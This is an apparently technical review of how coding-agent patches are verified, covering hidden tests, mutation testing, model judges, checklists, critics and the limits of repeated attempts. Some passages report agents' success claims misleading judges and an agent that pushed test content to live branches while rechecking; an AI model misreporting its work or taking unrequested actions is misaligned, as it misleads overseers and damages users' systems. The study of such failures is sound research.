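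An undetected mistake makes the next request harder. In a follow-up with five models, the next request failed 22–30% of the time after an undetected mistake, against 4–17% after verified work. Requests that follow a mistake tend to be difficult themselves, so Cuadron and Gupta had three of the models attempt the same requests starting from the developers' correct code. Their failure rates were 9 to 19 percentage points lower, although for one model the difference could be due to chance.

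The agents ran tests before 97% of their submissions. Of the submissions that followed a passing run of the agent's own tests, 8.3% failed the hidden tests for their request, compared with 8.6% of all submissions. About 59% of the wrong submissions came after a passing run, and these figures imply that about 61% of the correct ones did too. As a verifier, a passing run therefore has a true positive rate of about 61% and a false positive rate of about 59%, which makes it almost useless for telling correct submissions from wrong ones. The tests may still have helped earlier, since an agent fixes the errors they reveal before it submits. The mistakes that remain are mostly ones its tests cannot detect.

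Many of these mistakes broke behaviour that the agent itself had added. In one chain, GPT-5.6 had to extend some decorators (Python functions that modify other functions). It saw in the project's history that they were new, decided that no earlier behaviour needed preserving, and redesigned them. The redesign failed two hidden tests from an earlier request, which GPT-5.6 had completed in another conversation. Such failures are a good reason to keep every reproduction test in the repository, where it becomes a regression test for the next change.

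In another experiment, the harness sent the agent a message after each failed request, saying only that verification had failed, and allowed one repair. The share of completed chains rose from 51% to 59%, with gains of 1 to 22 points depending on the model. The message was based on the hidden tests, which few teams would have. The repairs also raised, by 3 to 9 points, the share of chains in which a passing test broke. Cuadron and Gupta compared kinds of feedback on two models and found that naming the failing tests in one message helped about as much as three rounds of the bare message.

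The hidden tests were also sometimes wrong. A language model re-examined failures that looked doubtful and attributed 795 of them, about 17% of all failures, to hidden tests that were stricter than the request or contradicted it. If those judgments were correct, the agents' scores are somewhat too low.

### Coverage and mutation testing

A team can estimate how good its tests are before relying on them. One measure is line coverage, the share of the program's lines that run during the tests. Low coverage is a warning, because a test cannot find a fault in a line that never runs. High coverage is much weaker evidence that the tests are good. The page-count function has one line of working code, so any call to it gives 100% coverage, even if the test asserts nothing.

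Mutation testing measures how well tests detect mistakes. A tool makes many copies of the program and introduces one small fault into each, for instance by replacing `<` with `<=`. Each faulty copy is a mutant, and a test kills a mutant by failing on it. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests kill.

A correct version of the page-count function is `(items + per_page - 1) // per_page`. The table shows what five mutants return with 10 items per page, with the wrong answers, which a test would catch, in bold.

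| Mutant | 25 items (correct: 3) | 20 items (correct: 2) | 21 items (correct: 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| `items // per_page` | **2** | 2 | **2** |
| `(items - per_page - 1) // per_page` | **1** | **0** | **1** |
| `(items + per_page) // per_page` | 3 | **3** | 3 |
| `(items + per_page + 1) // per_page` | 3 | **3** | 3 |
| `(items + per_page - 2) // per_page` | 3 | 2 | **2** |

A single test with 25 items kills two of the five mutants, a score of 40%. Adding a test with 20 items raises the score to 80%, and adding a third with 21 items raises it to 100%. Line coverage is 100% throughout. The third mutant gives the same answers as the agent's original bug, so a team that saw this mutant survive would have known its tests could not catch that bug.

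Some changes do not alter the program's behaviour. For example, `(items - 1) // per_page + 1` gives the same answers as the correct function, so no test can kill it, and it should not count towards the score. Such changes can be hard to recognise in a real program.

Mutation testing also treats the existing code as correct. If an agent misunderstands the issue and writes tests that agree with its patch, those tests may kill every mutant of the wrong patch. A high score would then show that the tests detect changes in the code, even though both the code and the tests are wrong.

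### Training a model to write tests that reject wrong patches

Mohsin and colleagues used planted faults to train Qwen3-Coder. They first fine-tuned it on 5,061 examples drawn from earlier attempts at 230 SWE-bench Verified issues, giving more weight to the better ones. Then they used reinforcement learning, with the model writing a patch and a test for each issue. The reward depended mostly on whether the patch passed the hidden tests, and partly on how many wrong patches the model's test rejected.

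The harness made these wrong patches from the model's own patch. Fixed rules introduced five classes of fault: boundary, value, logic, control flow and effect. A second model, Claude Opus 4.8, wrote plausible rewrites that behaved differently. The harness removed any variant that passed the hidden tests, because it might be correct. It also added wrong patches from the model's other attempts at the same issue, and checked that the model's test ran the changed lines. A variant counted as caught only if an assertion failed, so crashes did not count. If any variants survived, the harness showed them to the model, which had up to three rounds to improve its patch or test.

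In one Matplotlib task, the harness made eight variants of a patch that changed eleven lines. The model's final test caught all eight, while a test that only checked whether the reported error had gone away would have caught at most one.

| Stage | Assertions in the median test | Wrong repairs rejected | Correct repairs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 70.0% | 68.0% |
| After supervised training | 0 | 73.0% | 72.0% |
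| After reinforcement learning | 11 | 87.4% | 80.0% |

The researchers measured both percentage columns on a fixed set of repairs to issues they had kept out of training. The early tests lacked assertions but still rejected many repairs, perhaps because a script can also fail by crashing. Rejection and acceptance both improved, so the model did not simply learn to write tests that fail more often. The better tests alone raised the share of issues solved from 31.9% to 36.5% when the untrained model wrote the patches and the trained model only checked them.

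Only 41.7% of the repairs that the trained model's tests accepted were correct, up from 26.8% after supervised training. Precision remained low mainly because roughly nine in ten repairs in the collection were wrong, a share implied by the published rates.

The 87.4% figure may also be too high for a team checking another agent's patches. The trained model's tests rejected 91% of faults generated by the rules used in training, but only 74% of real mistakes made by independent systems. The second figure was still 12 points higher than after supervised training.

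Catching every planted fault guarantees less than one might expect. Mohsin and colleagues give a formula for a test that catches all of *M* faults drawn at random from some population. With 95% confidence, the share of that population it would miss is at most:

1 − 0.05^(1/*M*)

For eight faults this is 31%, and for a hundred it is 3%. The formula applies only if nobody revises the test after seeing which faults survive, but the model revised the test in this way during training. The formula also covers only the kinds of faults in that population, and other agents may make different kinds of mistakes.

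### Checking tests before using them

Benchmark builders have to decide whether to trust tests that a model wrote. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) has 248,853 such tests for 200 tasks. Each task gives an agent a working program, such as the database SQLite, that it can run but not read. The agent must write new code that behaves the same way.

Another agent wrote most of the tests by trying inputs on the real program and recording what happened. It tracked line coverage and kept adding tests for lines that had not yet run. On average the tests covered 79.7% of the lines, compared with 56.8% for the projects' own tests.

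The researchers kept a test only if it passed every time on the real program and failed on a dummy program that did nothing useful. The first requirement removes flaky tests and those with wrong expected answers, and the second removes tests that almost anything could pass. They also used a linter to flag weak assertions, such as those that only check whether the program exited normally, and had the agent rewrite them. The dummy passed an average of 18.5% of a task's tests without the linter and 3.7% with it, and the researchers deleted the tests that the dummy still passed. Four models scored 20 to 30 points lower on the stricter tests, but their ranking did not change.

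One surviving test checks that the compression tool zstd can detect a damaged file. It compresses some random data, confirms that zstd accepts the compressed file, overwrites one byte and confirms that zstd now reports an error. A dummy program that always reports success, or always reports an error, would fail one of the two checks.

Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, a set of 50 similar tasks, keeps both requirements and also removes duplicate tests. When the score is the share of tests passed, duplicates could give an agent credit several times for the same behaviour.

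A dummy program is easy to reject, so rejecting one does not show that a test can catch a subtle mistake. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* instead used 484 real patches that had passed the tests of SWE-Gym tasks but that language models had judged incorrect, with scripts to demonstrate the faults. It kept a new test only if the test failed on one of these patches and passed on the original code, on the developers' fix and on every other accepted patch that seemed correct. The last condition helps exclude tests that reject correct patches because they differ from the developers' fix. The 493 tests that met these conditions caught 264 of the wrong patches, and the other 220 still passed.

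## Using a model to judge patches and choose among several attempts

A language model can judge a patch by reading it, without the working test environment that many projects lack. It may also notice a fault that no test covers. But model judges make mistakes. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that five models often rejected code that met its requirements, and that asking them to explain their verdicts and propose fixes could make this worse. In *Bias in the Loop* (2026), two small Qwen models changed their verdicts in response to irrelevant cues, such as the order of two answers or an appeal to authority. Repeated runs of the same judge can also disagree, according to *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026).

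### From a yes or no to a score

The simplest judge reads the issue and the patch and answers whether the patch is correct. A language model assigns a probability to each word that could come next, so a harness can read the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as well as the answer itself:

score = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

Dividing by the sum removes the probability the model gave to other words. If "yes" has a probability of 0.60 and "no" has 0.15, the score is 0.80. Another patch with probabilities of 0.45 and 0.30 scores 0.60. The judge's answer is "yes" for both patches, but the first ranks higher.

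*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to grades. A model compares two attempts and grades each from 1 to 20. Instead of using the single most likely grade, the harness averages all 20 grades, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. On pairs of attempts from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, ordinary grades tied 26.7% of the time and weighted grades never tied. One weighted grading picked the correct attempt in 74.7% of pairs, about as often as the average of 16 ordinary gradings. Averaging 16 weighted gradings raised this to 77.5%.

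Breaking a tie doesn't always produce the right choice. For one pair of attempts at speeding up a database query, an ordinary judge using a five-point scale gave both the same score in 88 of 100 runs and scored the correct one higher in the other 12. The weighted 20-point grade was right in 77 runs and wrong in 23. That is still better than flipping a coin to settle the five-point judge's ties, which would be right in about 56 runs.

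Kwok and colleagues also used the method to choose among three attempts at each SWE-bench Verified task, one each from Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5. The judge was an older model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The attempts it chose solved 78.2% of tasks, compared with 76.1% for an average attempt and 84.4% for a perfect choice. Always submitting Claude's attempt would have solved 76.8%, only seven fewer of the 500 tasks than the judge's choices.

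### Judging the patch or the agent's account of it

A judge can also read the record of the agent's run, including the commands, their output and the agent's stated reasoning. In *R2E-Gym*, Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) trained a yes/no judge on the records of successful and failed attempts, then trained versions that received less information about each attempt. Each version chose among 26 attempts at every SWE-bench Verified task.

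| What the judge read | Correct verdicts | Tasks solved by its choices |
|---|---|---|
| Patch and full record | 71.8% | 42.8% |
| The same without the agent's reasoning | 68.8% | 41.4% |
| Patch only | 68.0% | 37.6% |

Jain and colleagues conclude that such judges rely more on the agent's reasoning than on the patch. In one failed SymPy attempt that the judge had accepted, they found that the judge gave the most attention to passages where the agent wrote that it had succeeded, including "Great! The fix works."

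The table supports this conclusion only in part. Removing the reasoning accounts for most of the loss in correct verdicts, but only 1.4 of the 5.2 points lost in choosing attempts. The rest of the record includes the output of test runs, which is legitimate evidence about the patch. High attention to a passage also doesn't prove that the passage determined the verdict. But the agent's claims of success can mislead a judge that reads them, so Raghavendra and colleagues showed their judges only the final patch.

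### Judges that explore the repository

The text of a patch often omits information a reviewer needs, such as whether the failing code calls the function that the patch changes. Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Dockerless*, built a judge that looks for this information first. It receives the issue, the agent's patch and the developers' own fix, called the reference patch. It uses the issue and the reference patch to write two to four questions, for example about where the fix must take effect or what else might break. A separate sub-agent researches each question by searching and reading files, without running the project's code. The judge then reads the answers and outputs 1 or 0, and the harness computes a score from the probabilities of those two digits, as with "yes" and "no".

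In one case, an agent fixed the colour of some text in Matplotlib by adding a condition to an existing line, whereas the developers had added a helper variable. The patch passed the hidden tests, but DeepSWE Verifier, an open model that does not search the repository, scored it 0.035. Dockerless scored it 0.996 after its sub-agents confirmed that the fix covered both axes of the plot.

Zeng and colleagues compared judges on 500 patches from SWE-bench Verified, half of them correct. Dockerless had an AUC of 81.0, meaning it scored a random correct patch above a random wrong one 81% of the time. GPT-5.4, given a single prompt, reached 75.9, and DeepSWE Verifier, the strongest of the open verifiers they tested, reached 66.7. On 276 patches from a benchmark covering several programming languages, Dockerless had a lower AUC of 72.1 but still came first.

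Exploring the repository explains little of this lead. Dockerless still had an AUC of 78.3 without asking any questions about the repository, and asking more than four did not help. GPT-5.4 is a tougher comparison than DeepSWE Verifier because it saw the same reference patch as Dockerless. Dockerless beat it by 5.1 points with only nine billion parameters, which suggests that training a judge for the task is worthwhile. But a new bug has no reference patch, so Dockerless in this form suits training and benchmarks, where the developers' fix is known, and can't be used to screen new work.

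The best way to train a judge seems to depend on its size. In *Aletheia*, Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026) trained models to pick the one correct program out of two to five answers to a programming-contest problem. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, benefited most from learning from verdicts it produced during training. The largest, with 14 billion, benefited most from reasoning before it answered. It did almost as well when it learned from a fixed set of verdicts instead of its own, which took about a fifth of the compute.

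### Judges that write a checklist first

The checklist verifier that Raghavendra and colleagues built, called Agentic Rubrics, needs no reference patch. Claude Sonnet 4.5 explores the repository and writes a list of about 20 items for the issue. The items cover the scope of the edits, the requirements in the issue, basic integrity (such as not weakening tests) and likely behaviour when the code runs. Each has a weight of 1, 2 or 3. GPT-5 then reads the patch and marks every item as met or not:

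score = total weight of the items met / total weight of all items

A patch that meets items of weight 3 and 1 but fails one of weight 2 would score 4/6, or 0.67.

The next table compares the checklist's result on Qwen3-Coder's attempts, given in the first section, with other ways of choosing among the 16 attempts at each task. It also adds a second small model, Qwen3-32B. The "patch classifier" is GPT-5 scoring the patch directly, without a checklist or access to the repository.

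| How the harness chose | Tasks solved, Qwen3-32B | Tasks solved, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| The patch most similar to the others | 33.2% | 47.6% |
| Tests written by Claude | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| Similarity to a fix written by Claude | 35.0% | 49.6% |
| Patch classifier | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| Checklist | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| Perfect choice | 51.4% | 65.6% |

The checklist came first for both models, beating the patch classifier by 3.5 and 4.0 points. Each figure has a standard error of about two points, so the size of the lead is uncertain. The checklist also cost less than the tests, at about $0.29 per task compared with $0.52. Claude's tests were barely better than picking the most typical patch, which requires no judge.

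The choice of model matters more for writing the checklist than for marking its items. Using checklists written by the best models to choose among Qwen3-Coder's attempts solved about 54% of tasks. When Qwen3-Coder wrote the checklists itself, the result was about 45%, worse than picking the most typical patch. With GPT-5-mini marking the items, the result was 52.6%, compared with 55.0% for GPT-5 at its highest reasoning effort.

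Access to the repository helped too. When Claude wrote checklists from the issue alone, results fell by 4.0 points for Qwen3-32B and 1.4 for Qwen3-Coder. Without access, Claude wrote one item about whether the patch changed the file that implements a certain feature. With access, it named the class `KeyboardTransform` in `transforms.py`, which made the equivalent item easier to mark consistently.

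A checklist that ranks attempts well may still work poorly as a pass/fail gate. The developers' own fixes scored only 0.82 on average, partly because some items were too specific about where to make the change. A threshold of 0.9 would probably reject many good patches, even though their scores could still rank them above wrong ones.

### Combining tests with a model's score

Jain and colleagues compared tests and a model judge as ways to choose among the same 26 attempts at each task. A single attempt by their agent solved 34.4% of tasks. Choosing with tests raised this to 43.7%, choosing with the yes/no judge raised it to 42.8%, and using both raised it to 51.0%. Choosing a correct attempt whenever there was one would have solved 64.4%.

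The generated tests and the model judge fail in different ways. A trained agent wrote the tests, and many either didn't reproduce the bug or failed on the correct fix. For most tasks, fewer than a fifth of the tests separated the top-ranked correct patches from the top-ranked wrong ones, which left many ties. A few tests were harmful because they passed wrong patches and failed correct ones. The judge's scores rarely tie, but a persuasive account of a bad patch can sway them.

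The combined method first keeps only the attempts that the judge scores highest. Among these it keeps the ones that do best on the project's existing tests, then ranks those by the judge's score plus the number of generated tests they pass. Since the judge's score is between 0 and 1, at this stage it only breaks ties between patches that pass the same number of generated tests. A patch that passes eight tests and scores 0.3 beats one that passes seven and scores 0.9, by 8.3 to 7.9.

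Each component improved the result. The full method reached 51.0%, compared with 47.4% for the judge and existing tests without the generated ones, and 49.8% when the method skipped its first step, in which the judge can remove patches before any test counts. More checking helped more than more attempts. Going from 16 attempts to 21 raised the result from 47.6% to 48.4%, while five more runs of the test-writing agent raised it to 49.3%. Raghavendra and colleagues likewise found that combining their checklist scores with generated tests worked better than using either alone.

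### Why more attempts stop helping

As the first section noted, more attempts raise the chance of success only up to the verifier's precision. To see why, suppose that a harness submits the first attempt its verifier accepts, and that attempts at a task are independent and each correct with probability *p*. The chance that the verifier accepts any given attempt is:

*s* = TPR × *p* + FPR × (1 − *p*)

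For the harness to submit attempt number *i* and be right, the verifier must reject the first *i* − 1 attempts and then accept a correct one. The probability of this is (1 − *s*)^(*i* − 1) × TPR × *p*. Adding these probabilities for up to *N* attempts gives:

chance of success = (TPR × *p* / *s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*)

The chance of submitting a correct patch is the verifier's precision on this task multiplied by the chance that it accepts at least one of the *N* attempts. Only the second factor depends on *N*. The chance that a submitted patch is correct equals the precision, whether the verifier accepts the first attempt or the hundredth.

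The next table uses the verifier from the first section, with a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 20%, on a task where 30% of attempts are correct. Its precision here is 67%.

| Attempts allowed | At least one is correct | Harness submits a correct patch | Harness submits a wrong patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 29% | 14% |
| 2 | 51% | 45% | 22% |
| 4 | 76% | 60% | 29% |
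| 8 | 94% | 66% | 33% |
| 16 | 99.7% | 67% | 33% |

After eight attempts there is almost nothing left to gain, though a correct patch is nearly always available by then.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan describe this limit in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They used the original HumanEval tests as the verifier and the much larger EvalPlus test sets to decide which answers were correct. Among answers that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were wrong more often. In many cases, a weaker model's precision (the share of its passing answers that were correct) was below the share of problems that GPT-4o solved on its first try, so no number of attempts would let the weaker model catch up. When the penalty for a wrong answer was four times the benefit of a correct one, the best number of attempts was at most five for all four models in that comparison. With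 a high enough penalty, the best number was zero.

Iyengar's results on the same data appear to contradict this. The original tests accepted 31% of GPT-4o's wrong answers, but only 1.5% of those from Vicuna-7B, a much weaker model. The stronger model can still have the higher precision, because far fewer of its answers are wrong.

### Submitting the highest-scoring attempt

A harness can exceed this limit if its verifier scores each attempt and the harness submits the one with the highest score. Iyengar proves that as the number of attempts grows, the chance of success approaches the precision among patches with the very highest scores, rather than the average precision among all accepted patches.

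Suppose the verifier in the table gives its top score to 50% of correct patches and 2% of wrong ones. With 30% of attempts correct, the precision at the top score is:

(0.50 × 0.30) / (0.50 × 0.30 + 0.02 × 0.70) = 91%

With enough attempts, the harness will choose a correct patch 91% of the time rather than 67%. But if 5% of correct patches and 5% of wrong ones get the top score, the same calculation gives 30%, no better than choosing at random. More attempts would then reduce success, because they make it more likely that some wrong patch gets a top score. Ranking helps only if the verifier is especially reliable at its highest scores.

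Outside programming, Iyengar found that choosing the answer with the highest combined score from a set of judges and reward models worked better than accept-or-reject judgements on one benchmark and worse on another. It solved 86–93% of problems in MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with about 81% for accepting or rejecting each answer. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, it answered only about 43% correctly, compared with 46–49% for a single accept-or-reject judgement.

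A harness can also rank patches by comparing them in pairs. In *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) had a small model, GPT-5.4 nano, make eight attempts at each SWE-bench Verified task. Model critics first removed patches they judged wrong, then a model compared the remaining patches in pairs, and the harness submitted the one that won the most comparisons. This solved 76.4% of tasks, compared with 67.0% for a single attempt and 79.0% for a perfect choice among the eight attempts.

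That is 78% of the possible gain. The same calculation gives about 56% for the checklist on Qwen3-Coder's attempts, 55% for the combined method in R2E-Gym, and 25% for the three-agent experiment by Kwok and colleagues. The studies used different attempts and judges, so we can't use these figures to rank the methods, but they show how much of the benefit of repeated attempts can depend on which attempt is chosen.

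In theory, even a judge slightly better than chance is enough. If it prefers the correct patch in a pair with probability ½ + σ, the chance that a majority of *r* independent votes is wrong is at most:

e^(−2*r*σ²)

On a fixed set of attempts by Qwen3.6-27B, giving the judge more of the repository to read raised σ from 0.04 to 0.09 and the share of the possible gain achieved from 24% to 40%. At σ = 0.09, the formula requires 185 independent votes to guarantee an error of 5% or less for one pair. Votes from a single model are unlikely to be independent, since it may misread the same patch in the same way every time.

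### Dividing a budget between attempts and checks

In one of Iyengar's experiments, a majority vote of nine judgements replaced a single judgement. On MATH-500, the share of correct answers accepted rose from 93.1% to 95.5%, but the share of wrong answers accepted rose from 50.7% to 53.4%. The second increase is proportionally larger, so precision fell slightly. A third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so more judgements mostly repeated the same mistakes. On GPQA, fewer judges accepted the wrong answers, and using nine judgements raised success by 1.2 points with four attempts and 4.8 points with 64.

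Because no fixed rule suits every case, Iyengar proposes a method called SPLIT that starts with a pilot. A team collects several attempts at each of a set of tasks, runs the verifier on them and determines which are correct. SPLIT uses these results to estimate how difficult the tasks are, how often the verifier errs and how strongly its errors are correlated. It then uses formulas like the one above to predict the success of each way to use the budget, and picks the best. On tasks outside the pilot, some version of SPLIT came within 0.8 points of the best choice in hindsight in every setting. Every fixed rule in the comparison lost at least 2.5 points in some setting.

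Iyengar tested different acceptance thresholds for patches on 492 SWE-bench Verified issues, using attempts and yes/no scores from R2E-Gym. With one attempt per issue, requiring a score of 0.5 cut the share of issues solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the judge rejected about 23% of the correct patches and there was no second attempt to replace them. SPLIT therefore used no verifier for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two and a stricter one for four or more.

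This calculation counts a wrong patch and no patch as equally bad. A team that would rather receive nothing than a wrong patch might still want the filter for a single attempt.

SPLIT had to account for differences between tasks because the judge was more lenient on easy issues. The version that did so lost an average of 0.33 points compared with the best threshold chosen in hindsight. A version that assumed the same error rates for every issue lost 2.36 points, only slightly less than the 2.62 lost by always using a threshold of 0.5. SPLIT also requires hidden tests or human review to establish which pilot attempts are correct.

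A harness that submits an accepted attempt without ranking can also stop at the first one and use the rest of its budget on other tasks, since further attempts at the same task can't improve the chance of success. In simulations with programming-contest problems, Iyengar found that this raised success by about half a point over a fixed plan. The gain was small partly because none of the models could solve most of the problems.

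*SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) also limits checking, but within a single attempt. Its verifier compares the agent's possible next actions only at the 3.43% of steps where a check seems likely to help. This raised the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks that MiniMax-M2.7 solved from 75.47% to 77.20%, at 1.09 times the cost. Checking every step cost much more and did not consistently improve results.

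## Where to place the check in the agent's run

A check that runs before the agent finishes gives it a chance to repair its work. After that, the harness can only use a check to accept the patch, discard it or choose another. Harnesses place checks at four points in the run.

| Placement | Who checks | Evidence | What follows if something is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions at the start | The coding agent | Whatever it chooses to run | The agent decides whether to fix it |
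| Reminders during work | The coding agent | Its recent edits, and the output of commands it then runs | The agent fixes it or carries on |
| Gate at completion | The agent again, or a program such as a test run | The finished patch and any output from the check | The harness refuses to stop and the agent continues |
| Separate review | A second model, called the critic | The task, the patch, a working copy of the project and sometimes the record of the run | The agent receives the critic's findings and revises the patch |

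Zhang and colleagues compared all four. Their 17 designs were two sets of opening instructions, three kinds of reminder, eight completion gates and four forms of separate review. They picked about 30 tasks each from Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, mixing easy and hard ones. Seven models, including Qwen3.8-Max, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, attempted each task three times under every design. Without any of the designs, the models solved an average of 55.1% of the Terminal-Bench tasks and 70.9% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks.

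Each cell in the table gives the Terminal-Bench figure first and the SWE-bench Verified figure second. Changes are in percentage points, and costs are multiples of the cost without the design.

| Placement | Average change, worst to best design | Largest loss for any one model | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | +1.2 to +3.3; −1.1 to +3.9 | −8.3; −5.7 | 1.03–1.08; 0.93–0.94 |
| Reminders | +3.5 to +5.4; −0.3 to +3.6 | −3.6; −4.6 | 0.90–1.12; 0.85–0.89 |
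| Completion gates | +0.7 to +6.0; −0.5 to +6.2 | −10.7; −9.2 | 1.60–1.76; 1.48–1.56 (gates that reject) |
| Separate review | +5.9 to +9.5; +3.9 to +6.6 | −1.2; −3.4 | 1.13–1.25; 1.00–1.04 |

Results for a single model are noisy. The published score changes imply about 84 runs per model and design on Terminal-Bench. If those runs were independent, the difference between two designs would have a standard error of nearly eight points for one model and about three for the average of all seven. The real standard errors are probably somewhat smaller, because every design was run on the same tasks. The average gains from separate review are large enough to take seriously, but most of the individual losses could be chance. On each benchmark, at least 16 of the 17 designs share one baseline, so if the baseline runs happened to score low, all of those designs would look better than they are.

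### Instructions and reminders

Under the opening instructions, the agent had to run its changes as a user would, read the real output and fix what was wrong. Placing them in the system prompt, which holds the agent's standing instructions, worked better than placing them at the end of the user's request.

Agents rarely check their work as they go. On Terminal-Bench, they followed only 6–14% of their edits with a recognisable check before editing again or finishing. When the harness sent a reminder after each edit, up to four times per run, agents ran a check within two turns in 58–72% of cases. Their output also fell by 14–25% on Terminal-Bench across the three reminder designs.

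After a reminder, the agent still has to work out what to check. DeepSeek V4-Flash had to speed up a database query that took four minutes. After several reminders, it got the query to run in under a second, confirmed that the results were identical and stopped. It failed because the query took 0.82 seconds, and the grader allowed only 5% more than the reference solution's 0.61 seconds.

### Completion gates that check nothing

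The gates in this experiment did not examine the patch. When the agent first tried to finish, the harness sent it a message, then accepted its next attempt regardless of what it had done in between. Some messages were requests to inspect or run the work. Others stated that an automated verification pass had found the task incomplete, although no such pass had taken place. Such a gate rejects every first submission and accepts every second one, so its verdict gives no information about the patch.

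After a false rejection, the median run continued for another 12–19 steps, depending on the model, and agents changed files in 86–96% of the affected runs. The extra work sometimes helped. For example, MiniMax-M2.5 had to write a search pattern that finds dates in log lines containing an internet address, and its pattern missed any date that came before the address. After a false rejection, it wrote more tests, noticed the omission and fixed it.

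Sometimes the extra work did damage. Kimi-K2.7-Code had set up a web server that publishes the contents of two Git branches. When asked to double-check, it pushed test content to both branches and left it there. It failed the task, which it had passed without the gate.

DeepSeek V4-Flash had the largest loss in the experiment. Its Terminal-Bench score fell by 10.7 points, or nine runs in 84, when a gate prompted it to run and check its work. The same words sent as a system message raised its score by 1.2 points, and the gate made no difference on SWE-bench Verified. The model may respond differently depending on who appears to be speaking, but much of the difference between the two Terminal-Bench results could be noise.

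Gates that could fire after 80% of the time had passed, as well as when the agent stopped, did better than gates that fired only when the agent stopped, perhaps because they left time for repairs. With early firing, the average gain from a false rejection rose from 2.1 to 6.0 points on Terminal-Bench and from 4.1 to 6.2 on SWE-bench Verified.

Zhang and colleagues recommend against asking an agent to recheck its own work at completion, because the gains are small for the cost. This advice doesn't apply to a gate that runs real tests. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, a message with no more detail than such a request helped the agents, but the harness sent it only after hidden tests had failed.

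If an agent must review itself, the prompt's wording can at least steer it away from repeating its own mistake. Mohsin and colleagues send the agent back to its patch up to three times and tell it to assume the patch is wrong. The agent must work out the correct result from the issue before looking at what the code returns.

### Review by a separate model

The critic in Zhang and colleagues' experiment was Qwen3.7-Plus, which costs less per token than most of the models it reviewed. It started with no memory of the agent's run. It could execute commands in the agent's workspace but had instructions not to change the work. It wrote a weighted list of requirements, tested each by running the software and returned a verdict with its evidence. The run ended if the critic approved. Otherwise, the agent revised the work once and the harness accepted the result without a second review.

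This uses less compute than a gate that always rejects, because the agent resumes only when the critic has found a problem. The agent also receives a description of the problem. In the task with dates and internet addresses, the critic tried the line "logged 2024-05-20 from 192.168.1.1" and reported that the pattern matched nothing. When it received only the false rejection, MiniMax had to find this case itself.

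Some critics received only the task and the changes, while others also received the record of the agent's run. The record helped on Terminal-Bench, where critics with it added 8.4 and 9.5 points, compared with 5.9 and 6.9 for critics without it. It did not help on SWE-bench Verified, and it raised the critic's cost by 29–43%. Zhang and colleagues recommend giving the critic only the task and the changes by default.

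The SWE-bench gains depend heavily on one model, Kimi-K2.7-Code, which improved by 13.8 to 20.7 points with a critic. Without it, the average gains for the four review designs would be 1.9 to 4.8 points.

Further review on Terminal-Bench raised accuracy by a few more points:

| Review | Tasks solved | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| One critic, one round | 62.7% | $0.47 |
| Two critics, one round | 64.4% | $0.60 |
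| Four critics, one round | 65.8% | $0.62 |
| One critic, two rounds | 65.6% | $0.61 |
| One critic, four rounds | 66.1% | $0.77 |

Four critics require less work than four rounds because the agent receives all their findings together and revises once. A second round again affected models differently, raising Qwen3.7-Max from 59.5% to 70.2% but lowering Kimi from 60.7% to 58.3%. Review can also come too late. One critic correctly reported that a program failed to clean up after a cancelled job, but the run hit its 45-minute limit before the agent finished the repair.

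### A verifier stage that did not help

*Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (Pan, Zou and colleagues, 2026), however, reports lower scores with a separate verifier. The experiment gave GPT-5.4 a basic harness and added one component at a time. The verifier checked the proposed answer, ran at least one independent test where it could, and returned a verdict with a report. With it, the score on SWE-bench Verified fell from 75.2% to 74.4%, and the score on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks, fell from 41.7% to 33.3%.

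These figures come from 125 SWE-bench tasks and 36 OSWorld tasks, so the losses amount to one task and three tasks.

Pan and colleagues suggest that the verifier's criteria for success differed from the grader's. In one SymPy task, the verifier reported the issue as solved, but the patch failed one of the hidden tests. The verifier did better on a Django task, where it reran tests of the affected feature and inspected the database queries that the patched code produced. These checks were close to what the grader tested, and the patch passed.

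The SymPy case is a clear false positive, but it is weak evidence that the verifier lowered the score. The basic harness solved that task, while four other versions, each with a different added component and no separate verifier, failed it. Something else about the more elaborate harnesses may therefore have caused the failure. A verifier that wrongly accepts a patch also does no worse on that task than having no verifier, unless its presence changes how the agent works.

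### Reconciling the two results

Small samples account for much of the disagreement. When Pan and colleagues compared other pairs of harnesses on the same 125 tasks, 10 to 15 tasks changed outcome in each comparison, some for the better and some for the worse. If ten tasks change at random, the net result typically moves by about three tasks. A loss of one task is therefore compatible with a true effect between roughly −6 and +5 points, a range that includes some of the gains Zhang and colleagues found. On OSWorld, even if only three tasks changed and all three got worse, three random changes would all go the same way a quarter of the time.

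Model strength may also matter, since a stronger agent leaves fewer mistakes for a reviewer to find. *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) reports a second review pass by GPT-5.5 on 470 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The number solved rose from 380 to 385, with seven tasks fixed and two broken, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In one of the two broken tasks, the review removed part of a working fix to Sphinx, a documentation tool. But this pass continued from the agent's own conversation and was told not to run tests, so it was a weaker form of review than Zhang and colleagues' critic. In their experiment, Qwen3.8-Max gained from all four review designs on both benchmarks, which suggests that a capable agent can still benefit from a cheaper critic.

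A third possibility is that a critic helps mainly by telling the agent what to repair. In *Beyond the Verdict*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this on programming-contest problems. They trained a critic called Arbiter to give a verdict, a written diagnosis and a small program that generates an input on which the solution fails. Two models then revised faulty solutions up to eight times with different kinds of feedback. The table gives GPT-OSS-120B's average best score out of 100 on the two harder groups of problems.

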